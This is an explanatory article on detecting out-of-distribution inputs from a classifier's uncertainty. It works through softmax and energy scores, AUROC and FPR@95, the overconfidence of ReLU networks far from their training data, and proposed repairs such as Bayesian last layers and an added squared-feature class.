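# When a classifier's uncertainty can detect out-of-distribution inputs: task difficulty and class separability

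## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's uncertainty?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). OOD detection is needed because a classifier has a fixed list of answers. One built to tell cats from dogs will return "cat" or "dog" even for a photograph of an airplane. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives two examples: a food classifier that receives users' selfies, and a self-driving car that should hand control to a person when an unfamiliar object appears on the road.

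The simplest method uses only the classifier's own output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed treating an input as suspect if the classifier's highest class probability is low.

### From an input to a measure of uncertainty

A neural-network classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the input, say an image, into a vector of numbers, the final-layer features. One last layer turns the features into a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

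$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier assigns logits of 3, 1 and 0 to the classes cat, dog and rabbit. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 8, 6 and 5 would give the same result.

A classifier of this kind is discriminative, meaning it models the probability of a label given an input but does not estimate how probable the input itself is. The three probabilities sum to one for an airplane just as they do for a cat, so no probability is left for "none of these". Any sign that an input is unfamiliar has to come from how evenly the probability is spread over the known classes, or from the size of the logits used to compute it.

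Several scores are meant to capture that sign. Softmax confidence, also called maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest class probability, which is 0.844 in the example. Subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score. Predictive entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, uses the probabilities of all the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally probable. With three classes, the maximum is 1.10, and the entropy in the example is 0.52.

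The other two common scores use the logits directly, without the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit, which is 3 in the example. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, $E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ in its simplest form, which is −3.17 in the example and should be lower for familiar inputs. Adding 5 to every logit does not change confidence or entropy, but it raises the maximum logit to 8 and lowers the energy to −8.17. So these two scores retain the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the maximum logit (−3.17 + 3 = −0.17, the logarithm of 0.844).

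Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. An image from CIFAR-10 and a photograph of a house number got nearly the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. This is a single pair chosen to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show which score is better on average.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

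An input can be unusual because of semantic shift or covariate shift. Semantic shift means that the input belongs to a new class, like the airplane. None of the available labels is correct for it, so the only good response is to reject it. Covariate shift means that a known class looks different but its label is still valid. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog, and counts such images as in-distribution.

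According to Yang and colleagues, most research on OOD detection is about semantic shift, so an OOD input usually means one from a class absent from training. They allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the system to reject any input that departs from the training data, including blurred images.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a formal definition. Roughly, a distribution over inputs and labels is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. By this definition, a photograph of a wolf is OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier no matter how much the wolf looks like a dog, because the label "wolf" never occurs in training. The detector doesn't receive that label, however, and has only the photograph to go on.

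Inputs that resemble the known classes, like the wolf, are called near OOD, and inputs that clearly do not are called far OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put other collections of object photographs in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, they found no clear way to sort by meaning, so they sorted by how well existing detectors did. "Near" for ImageNet therefore means hard to detect. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD differs from the training data only by semantic shift, while far OOD also has an obvious covariate shift.

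Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, also deals with unknown classes, but it requires the system to assign known inputs to their correct classes as well. Given a photograph of a cat, a known class, a detector only has to accept it as familiar, while an open-set recogniser must also label it "cat". In practice the fields differ little. Yang and colleagues write that OOD detection should not harm classification either, and they attribute much of the difference to habit, since researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while researchers in OOD detection take the unknown inputs from other datasets. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that those that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

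### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR@95

An uncertainty score can be used as a detector by picking a threshold and flagging every input whose uncertainty exceeds it. Nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, so people usually set the threshold using only in-distribution data, so that the detector accepts a high share of in-distribution inputs, often 95%.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect score.

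For example, suppose five ID inputs have uncertainties of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs have uncertainties of 0.08, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. There are 20 ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The OOD value of 0.08 is higher than two of the ID values, 0.40 and 0.50 are each higher than four, and 0.70 is higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher uncertainty in 15 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

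FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar at that threshold. With only five ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it must be above 0.60, and three of the four OOD inputs are accepted too. The FPR@95 is therefore also 0.75, by coincidence, and lower is better. A threshold of 0.35 would have rejected one ID input and accepted only one OOD input.

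The two measures can disagree. When Liu and colleagues tested with house numbers as the OOD inputs, replacing softmax confidence with the energy score improved the FPR@95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but slightly worsened the AUROC, from 91.9% to 91.0%. The FPR@95 also depends on which class is called positive, though the AUROC does not. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, call OOD inputs the "positive" class. Taken literally, this makes FPR@95 the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs, which would be three of five, or 0.60, in the hand-counted case.

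Three of the five pairs in the wrong order involve the OOD input at 0.08, on which the classifier is nearly certain. The other two involve the ID input at 0.60, which scores above the OOD inputs at 0.40 and 0.50. The classifier is fairly uncertain about those two OOD inputs, and they rank wrongly only because it is even more uncertain about that ID input. Detection depends on how the two distributions of scores compare, so it can fail because the classifier is certain about OOD inputs or because it is uncertain about ID inputs.

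Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace both failures to the same mistake. Softmax confidence measures uncertainty about which known label is right, but detectors use it to measure uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any known class. An airplane looks nothing like a cat, but it can still have the features that separate cats from dogs, and the classifier then labels it confidently. Confidence can also be high because an input is very far from the training data. The opposite failure happens when the known classes resemble one another. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that a classifier with many similar classes divides its probability among them, so an ordinary image can get a low confidence because its exact class is hard to determine.

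A classifier's uncertainty on familiar inputs therefore matters as much as its response to unfamiliar ones. Uncertainty on familiar inputs depends on task difficulty (how much error remains on the known classes even for a good classifier) and class separability (how far apart those classes are relative to their spread).

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well softmax confidence identifies misclassified inputs and OOD inputs across images, text and speech. They wrote that softmax probabilities are poor guides to how likely a classifier is to be right, but that they tend to be lower for errors and OOD inputs than for correctly classified inputs, and a detector needs only that difference.

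Their image results show that the level of confidence on unfamiliar inputs can vary widely with little change in how well confidence ranks them below familiar ones. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but its confidence on real digits was mostly higher still, so the AUROC for telling the two apart was 90%. A classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, gave pictures of scenes an average confidence of only 56%, yet its AUROC was almost the same, at 91%.

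The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers both had an average confidence of 77% on random noise, but the AUROC for detecting the noise was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. The most likely reason for the gap is that the CIFAR-100 classifier was less confident on familiar test images, since it got 20.7% of them wrong, compared with 5.0% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. This is an inference, because the two classifiers' confidence scores on noise could have the same average but different spreads.

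Text gave more mixed results. With 15 newsgroup topics as known classes and five held out as unknown, the AUROC was 75%; on two collections of Reuters news stories, it was 92% and 95%. A part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but words from weblogs with only 61%, not far above chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the lower figure to weblogs being closer than tweets to newspaper style. This is also a case of covariate shift, since the parts of speech are the same in weblogs. For speech, with background noise or Chinese speakers as the OOD material, the overall AUROC was 97%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained an extra component that beat softmax confidence on some of these tasks, so they regarded softmax confidence as a baseline for later work to improve on.

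### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction to the distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that more training data would not remove, because the labels are noisy or the classes overlap, as when a photograph shows both a cat and a dog. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. The boundary depends partly on how one poses the problem, since measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too (*JUCAL*, 2026).

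Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are usually measured with several plausible models instead of one. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, known as mutual information, is the epistemic part. If two models both give cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each, the total is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog", the average prediction and the total are the same as before, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

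These definitions are not fully settled. *Position* (2025) describes a state in which only two contradictory models remain possible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is measured by how many models remain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the mutual information stays at $\log 2$ no matter how much data the model gets from the distribution it will be used on, although a single observation of a different kind would reduce it to zero. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to the use of two words for more than two concepts.

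A single network does not provide such a breakdown. It might give softmax outputs of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog both for a photograph of the two animals and for an airplane that falls between the two classes. A threshold on confidence would treat these images the same way.

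## How does a classifier's uncertainty behave far from its training data?

Most standard classifiers do not become less certain as inputs move away from their training data. Their uncertainty depends on where an input lies relative to the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two classes tie for the highest score. An input can be far from both the training data and the boundary.

### A linear classifier on the plane

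Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and its inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ on a plane. The class probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so we can use a single logit, $2x_1$. The probability of class A is then $\sigma(2x_1)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the decision boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$. Suppose also that the training points of class A cluster around $(1, 0)$ and those of class B around $(-1, 0)$.

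At $(1, 0)$, in the middle of the A cluster, confidence is 0.88. At $(10, 0)$, far outside the cluster, it is within a few billionths of 1. At $(0, 100)$, much farther away, it is 0.5, the minimum with two classes. A detector based on confidence would flag $(0, 100)$ but accept $(10, 0)$, scoring it as more in-distribution than the training data. It would also accept $(1, 100)$, where confidence is again 0.88.

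Confidence is below 0.88 exactly where $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. The uncertain region is therefore a band along the decision boundary rather than a shell around the data. Because the band has a constant width, it contains a smaller fraction of the points farther from the origin, about 6% on a circle of radius 10 around the origin and 0.6% on a circle of radius 100. An input far away in a random direction will almost always get a higher confidence than a typical training point.

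### ReLU networks far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, t)$ for an input $t$.

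Every hidden unit is thus either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so its logits are an affine function of the input:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row for each class, and $a$ is a vector of constants. A different pattern of on and off units gives a different $V$ and $a$. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so it is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of finitely many affine pieces. Convolutional layers, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this property.

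Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that if two points lie in a region, so does the line segment between them. The ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$. Each logit is a straight line in $\alpha$, and the line with the steepest upward slope ends up on top. If that line belongs to class $m$, its probability is

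$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq m} e^{-\alpha (v_m - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_m}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability tends to 1. This is Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues.

For example, suppose the logits for cat, dog and rabbit in the last region are $0.3\alpha + 1$, $0.1\alpha + 2$ and $-0.2\alpha + 4$. At $\alpha = 10$ they are 4, 3 and 2, and the confidence in "cat" is 0.67. At $\alpha = 30$ they are 10, 5 and −2, and the confidence is 0.993. At $\alpha = 100$ it is practically 1. The confidence rises because the logit for "cat" has the largest slope, not because the input has become more like a cat.

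The theorem requires that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Two classes with identical rows would have the same slope in every direction, so the gap between them would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly violate it unless its output were constant, and a violation affects only the region where it occurs. The theorem also holds for "almost any" input rather than every input, because it leaves out directions in which the two leading classes have equal slopes, such as the direction straight up the boundary in the linear example.

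Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. This cannot solve the problem, because the scaled logits are still linear in $\alpha$. With $T = 10$, the confidence in "cat" still reaches 0.993, but at $\alpha = 255$ instead of $\alpha = 30$. The maximum logit and the energy score have the same problem. If the steepest slope is positive, the largest logit grows without limit, so by both scores the input looks more and more familiar.

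Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by finding the smallest factor by which they had to multiply images of uniform random noise for confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN (house numbers). They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where confidence was highest. This raised the median factor to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training can push the overconfident region further out, but the network remains piecewise affine.

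### A network whose confidence does fall with distance

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. They compute each logit by comparing the input $x$ with the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each training point adds a term to the logits that shrinks with distance from that point, at a rate controlled by $\gamma$. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

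Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives the distance at which this happens. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point, and let $\alpha$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With three classes, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the required distance is about 2.4. For any input further than that from every training point, the classifier gives each class a probability between 0.32 and 0.35. The linear classifier has no such region of uncertainty around the training data. Hein and colleagues described proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

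### Using several networks

The theorem on ReLU networks is about a single network's confidence. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) asked whether methods that combine several networks avoid the problem. These include ensembles, which train several networks separately, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with hidden units switched off at random each time. They were concerned with medical data, where a single measurement in a patient's record might be extreme, so they scaled one input coordinate and kept the others fixed.

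They proved that four measures of uncertainty then converge to fixed values: softmax confidence, predictive entropy, mutual information, and the variance of the class probabilities across the networks. The proof assumes that the matrix $V$ has no zero entries in the last region each network reaches. Under this assumption, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity as the coordinate grows, and the softmax output converges. If the slopes along that coordinate also differ between classes, each network's softmax output converges to a probability of 1 for one class.

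However, a fixed value can still be high. When two networks are certain of the same class far from the data, their mutual information is zero and the input looks familiar. It rises to $\log 2$ if they are certain of different classes, as in the earlier cat-and-dog example. The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but it does not show that the final level is too low to flag OOD inputs. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that this level depends on how much the networks disagree, but they leave the exact relationship open. Their conclusion that such methods cannot detect OOD inputs reliably is therefore stronger than the theorem alone supports.

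The experiments used the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble produced large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent with an anchored ensemble, which is trained to encourage differences between its networks. This fits the idea that disagreement between networks is what matters.

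Uncertainty kept changing along the decision boundaries. Scaling one coordinate eventually moves an input away from a boundary, unless the boundary runs parallel to that axis. If it does, $V$ can contain zeros and the theorem does not apply. This happens with the linear classifier above, because its logit ignores $x_2$. On the half-moons, about 6.3% of the points plotted for a single network had a matrix with a zero entry, all in one outer region.

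### Repair by a Bayesian last layer

One proposed repair changes only the network's last layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the usual single set of last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution and averaged the resulting predictions. They obtained the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which requires no retraining. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights and is wide in directions where the training data only weakly constrain them.

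For two classes, the confidence is approximately $\sigma(|z|)$, with

$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

Here $\phi$ is the vector of final-layer features, $\mu$ is the mean of the weights and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. The numerator is the ordinary logit. The denominator grows with the spread of the logit over the plausible weights. Far from the data both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio levels off. Theorem 2.4 of Kristiadi and colleagues gives an upper limit on the far-away confidence:

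$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

The quantity $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weights' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction the data determine best. The repair does not change the decision boundary, because $z$ is zero exactly when the ordinary logit is zero, so accuracy stays the same.

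The linear classifier illustrates what the theorem guarantees. Its weights are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Suppose the training data determine the weight for $x_1$ well, with a variance of 0.1, but hardly constrain the weight for $x_2$, which has a variance of 10. Accounting for this uncertainty leaves confidence at $(1, 0)$ at 0.88, but lowers it at $(10, 100)$ from almost 1 to 0.53, because the effect of $x_2$ is very uncertain that far out. At $(10, 0)$, however, confidence is still 0.9999, and the theorem's upper limit is 0.99996. The theorem guarantees that confidence far from the training data stays below some number less than 1, but that number can be very close to 1. It does not guarantee that a distant input gets a lower confidence than a training input.

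In practice, the repair often did better than that. Kristiadi and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of easily confused classes and tested them on uniform noise multiplied by 100.

| Two-class task from | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Bayesian last layer | Mean confidence on familiar images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2% | 99.6% | 99.9%, 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.3% | 99.5% | 96.3%, 76.4% |
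| SVHN | 50.5% | 99.8% | 99.4%, 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5% | 93.6% | 94.5%, 66.7% |

An AUROC near zero means that the classifiers were more confident on almost all the noise than on almost all the real images, as we would expect from the theorem on ReLU networks. The repair reversed the ranking, but it also made the classifiers much less confident on familiar images. The test also favoured the repair, because Kristiadi and colleagues had tuned the width of the Gaussian partly to give low confidence on uniform noise, and the test inputs were scaled-up uniform noise.

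The theorem covers only two classes and relies on the approximate formula for $z$. With more classes, the results were good but inconsistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer lowered the mean confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, with an AUROC of 100%. For the ten-class MNIST network, confidence stayed at 99.9% and the AUROC was only 9.6%. A version that puts a distribution over the weights of all layers, which needs more computation, reached an AUROC of 97.3% on the same test.

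Confidence that stays below 1 far from the data can still be high. In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) traced this remaining overconfidence to how fast the variance of the logits grows. In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the variance grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the denominator of $z$ grows only as fast as the numerator. Kristiadi and colleagues added a random function, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features, whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator then outgrows the numerator, and confidence falls to $1/K$ far away, for any number of classes. The added function does not change the mean of the logits.

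### Repair by an added class

Another repair gives the classifier an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class guarantees nothing far away, since its logit is one more straight line and need not have the steepest slope. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the final-layer features:

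$$z_{K+1} = w^\top \phi^2 + b$$

The square applies to each feature separately, and all the weights in $w$ must be positive. When the features grow in proportion to distance, the ordinary logits grow at most that fast, while the extra logit grows with the square of the distance and overtakes them.

In the linear example, let the logits of A and B be $x_1$ and $-x_1$, so that they differ by $2x_1$ as before, and let the extra logit be $0.2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - 3$. The extra class gets a probability of 2% at $(1, 0)$, 99.9% at $(10, 0)$, and almost 100% at $(0, 100)$. The classifier now accepts only inputs inside a closed curve around the data. The curve crosses the horizontal axis about 7.1 units from the origin and the vertical axis about 3.9 units from the origin.

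Rashid and colleagues proved that, for any network with this extra class, the probability of an original class never tends to 1 along a ray. They also proved that, for ReLU networks under a condition on identical rows like the one in the earlier theorem, the extra class has the highest probability far away for almost every input. This guarantee is stronger than the Bayesian last layer's, but the method requires training on OOD examples, for which they used 300,000 random images.

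The far-away test inputs were uniform noise, either multiplied by 10,000 or moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. The method's FPR@95 was 0% for all five training datasets, compared with at least 99.4% for ordinary networks. A network trained with an energy-based loss accepted all of the far-away inputs on four of the five datasets. A network with an ordinary extra class, trained on the same OOD images, gave erratic results. For CIFAR-100, its FPR@95 averaged 20% over five runs, with an error of 20 points, as would happen if one run failed completely and the other four detected every input.

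### Inputs with limits

All of these theorems describe what happens as an input moves outwards without limit. Time is one input that can behave somewhat like this. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict the stage of a patient's disease from brain scans and a point in time. Their training data came from 2005–2008 and some of their test data from 2016–2025, so the time input went far beyond its training range. They proved that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes overconfident in such long-term predictions and found that a Bayesian last layer reduced this overconfidence.

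Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually scaled to 0 and 1, so moving an image outwards along a ray soon produces something that is no longer an image. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason.

A classifier can be highly confident on meaningless images even when their pixel values stay within the valid range, but an unfamiliar image doesn't necessarily get high confidence. When Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled-up noise to the valid range, ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. These images are unusual even for noise. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, clipping would set nearly nine in ten pixel values to the maximum, leaving an almost white image. On milder noise, made from blurred random pixels and scrambled photographs, the CIFAR-10 network had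 a mean confidence of 82.5% and an AUROC of 83%. The mean confidence reached 100% and the AUROC fell to 3.5% only when the researchers searched near each noise image for the one with the highest confidence.

Confidence far from the training data also depends on the type of network. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input separately, keeps the logits within fixed limits, so confidence cannot tend to 1, although it may still come close. Many recent networks replace ReLU with a smooth activation function such as GELU, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to these networks. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that it does not automatically extend. The GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and grows on the other.

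The extra-class experiments suggest that the far-away guarantee matters little for ordinary images. On a mixture of photographs, other pictures and noise, all within the valid range of pixel values, Rashid and colleagues found an average FPR@95 of 6.0% for their CIFAR-10 classifier and 5.7% for one with an ordinary extra class, which has no such guarantee. The classifier with no extra class had 51.1%. Both extra classes were trained on the same OOD images, so most of the improvement probably came from those images and not from the squared features.

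## Why does softmax confidence still flag many unfamiliar images?

Softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images much better than chance, even though ordinary classifiers aren't trained on any. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examines why. In the published results it collects, softmax confidence has AUROCs of roughly 75% to 99%, and methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points.

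In their explanation, training tends to spread the classes evenly in feature space, which leaves large uncertain regions between them. Deep networks also tend to respond weakly, or in unusual combinations, to images without the features that distinguish the known classes, so many unfamiliar images end up in the uncertain regions. This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks and rays, which does not directly apply to images.

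### The region where a detector flags an input

The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector $w_k$, the class vector, for each class $k$. The logit of class $k$ is the dot product of $w_k$ with the final-layer features $z$, plus a constant bias. Softmax confidence depends on the input only through $z$, so we can ask which values of $z$ would make a detector flag an input.

Pearce and colleagues define the "valid OOD region" as the set of feature vectors on which the classifier is more uncertain than on nearly all of the training data, for example 95% of it. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training data flags inputs inside this region and accepts the rest. The share of OOD inputs outside the region is therefore the FPR@95, except that the threshold comes from training data instead of new in-distribution data.

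With two classes, the region is a band along the decision boundary, like the uncertain band of the linear classifier on the plane. Tight, well-separated classes make this band wider, which leaves more room for detection. Suppose the feature vectors' signed distances from the boundary are normally distributed within each class, with means of 4 and −4 and a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of the training data then lies more than 2.36 units from the boundary, so the band extends 2.36 units to either side. If the standard deviation is 2, the band extends only 0.85 units. An OOD input at a distance of 1.5 would count as unfamiliar in the first case but not in the second.

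A score based on the density of the training features flags a larger region of feature space than softmax confidence does. It flags any feature vector outside the clusters of training data, including one far behind a cluster on the side away from the decision boundary. Softmax confidence misses such inputs because it is very high there. Pearce and colleagues later used this difference to work out why softmax confidence fails.

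### Evenly spaced class vectors

The class vectors determine where the decision boundaries lie. Suppose there are $K$ of them, each with length 1, that all pairs have the same angle $\theta$ between them, and that they sum to zero. The squared length of their sum is then

$$0 = K + K(K-1)\cos\theta$$

which gives $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$. Two class vectors point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, ten are about 96° apart, and a hundred are almost perpendicular. No arrangement of $K$ vectors has a larger minimum angle.

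Training favours this arrangement because it keeps the correct logit well above the others. Pearce and colleagues proved that the arrangement minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, plus a penalty on large weights. In the best arrangement, the features of each class also form a tight cluster in the direction of its class vector, and the biases are zero. The proof assumes that the classes are equally common, that their features follow normal distributions with means of equal length, and that there are at least $K-1$ features.

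The trained networks they examined came reasonably close. Biases were small, the class vectors had similar lengths, and the cosines between them were near $-1/(K-1)$. The match was weaker with many classes, where the vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions.

If the class vectors are unevenly arranged, confidence can rise as the features become less typical. Suppose three class vectors lie on a plane at $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, so none points down. A feature vector at $(1, 0)$ exactly matches the third class and gets a confidence of 0.665. Turning it about 26° downwards, to $(0.9, -0.44)$, makes it a worse match but raises its confidence to 0.700. This happens because the logit of the third class falls by only 0.1, while the logit of the class at $(0, 1)$ falls by 0.44.

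There are no such gaps when the class vectors are evenly spaced. For three evenly spaced classes, Pearce and colleagues showed that confidence falls as a feature vector turns from its class vector towards another. Confidence also falls if the feature vector tilts out of the plane containing all three class vectors, because this shrinks the differences between the logits. They made a similar argument for many classes, treating the class vectors as perpendicular.

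To test whether the spacing matters, they trained a small convolutional network, LeNet, on three classes of MNIST digits and used Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, as the OOD data. They froze the class vectors in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% for every arrangement, but the AUROC for detecting clothing varied greatly. It was high only when the vectors were evenly spaced or when the network could learn them as usual.

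This is strong evidence that the arrangement affects detection, because the researchers changed it directly and accuracy stayed the same. But the experiment covers only one easy task, with three runs per arrangement. An even arrangement also does not guarantee detection. Pearce and colleagues trained another network on points in a plane, and it learned well-spaced boundaries but still gave high confidence to distant inputs.

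### Weak responses and unusual combinations

The two networks differ in how they turn inputs into features. The early layers of an image classifier detect general patterns such as edges, while the later layers specialise in whatever separates the known classes. A convolutional filter compares each patch of its input with a pattern of weights and responds most strongly when they match. An image from an unfamiliar class is less likely to contain the patterns that the later layers detect, so its final-layer feature vector tends to be shorter. If the image contains some of these patterns, they are often in a combination that never occurs in training, so the vector points in an unusual direction.

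We can see how this affects confidence by writing the logit, without its bias, in terms of lengths and angles:

$$w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the class vector. Halving the length of $z$ halves every logit, which has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 2$. Shortening the features therefore always lowers confidence. An unusual direction generally lowers confidence too if the class vectors are evenly spaced. In ResNet18 networks, a common type of image classifier, Pearce and colleagues found that OOD images tended to have both shorter features and a smaller cosine to the nearest class vector.

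They also searched for the images that a digit classifier labels with the highest confidence. They shrank MNIST digits to 9×9 pixels and made every pixel black or white, which leaves $2^{81}$ possible images, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. After training a convolutional network on the shrunken digits, they gave it more than 100 million random images and picked out the five with the highest confidence for each digit. All of these images were noisy, but they contained shapes resembling the digit.

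The result suggests that even a randomly chosen image needs something like the training features to get high confidence. However, the researchers only inspected the 50 most confident images by eye, which does not show how often random images get higher confidence than real digits. A deliberate search could also find a misleading image that random sampling would almost certainly miss.

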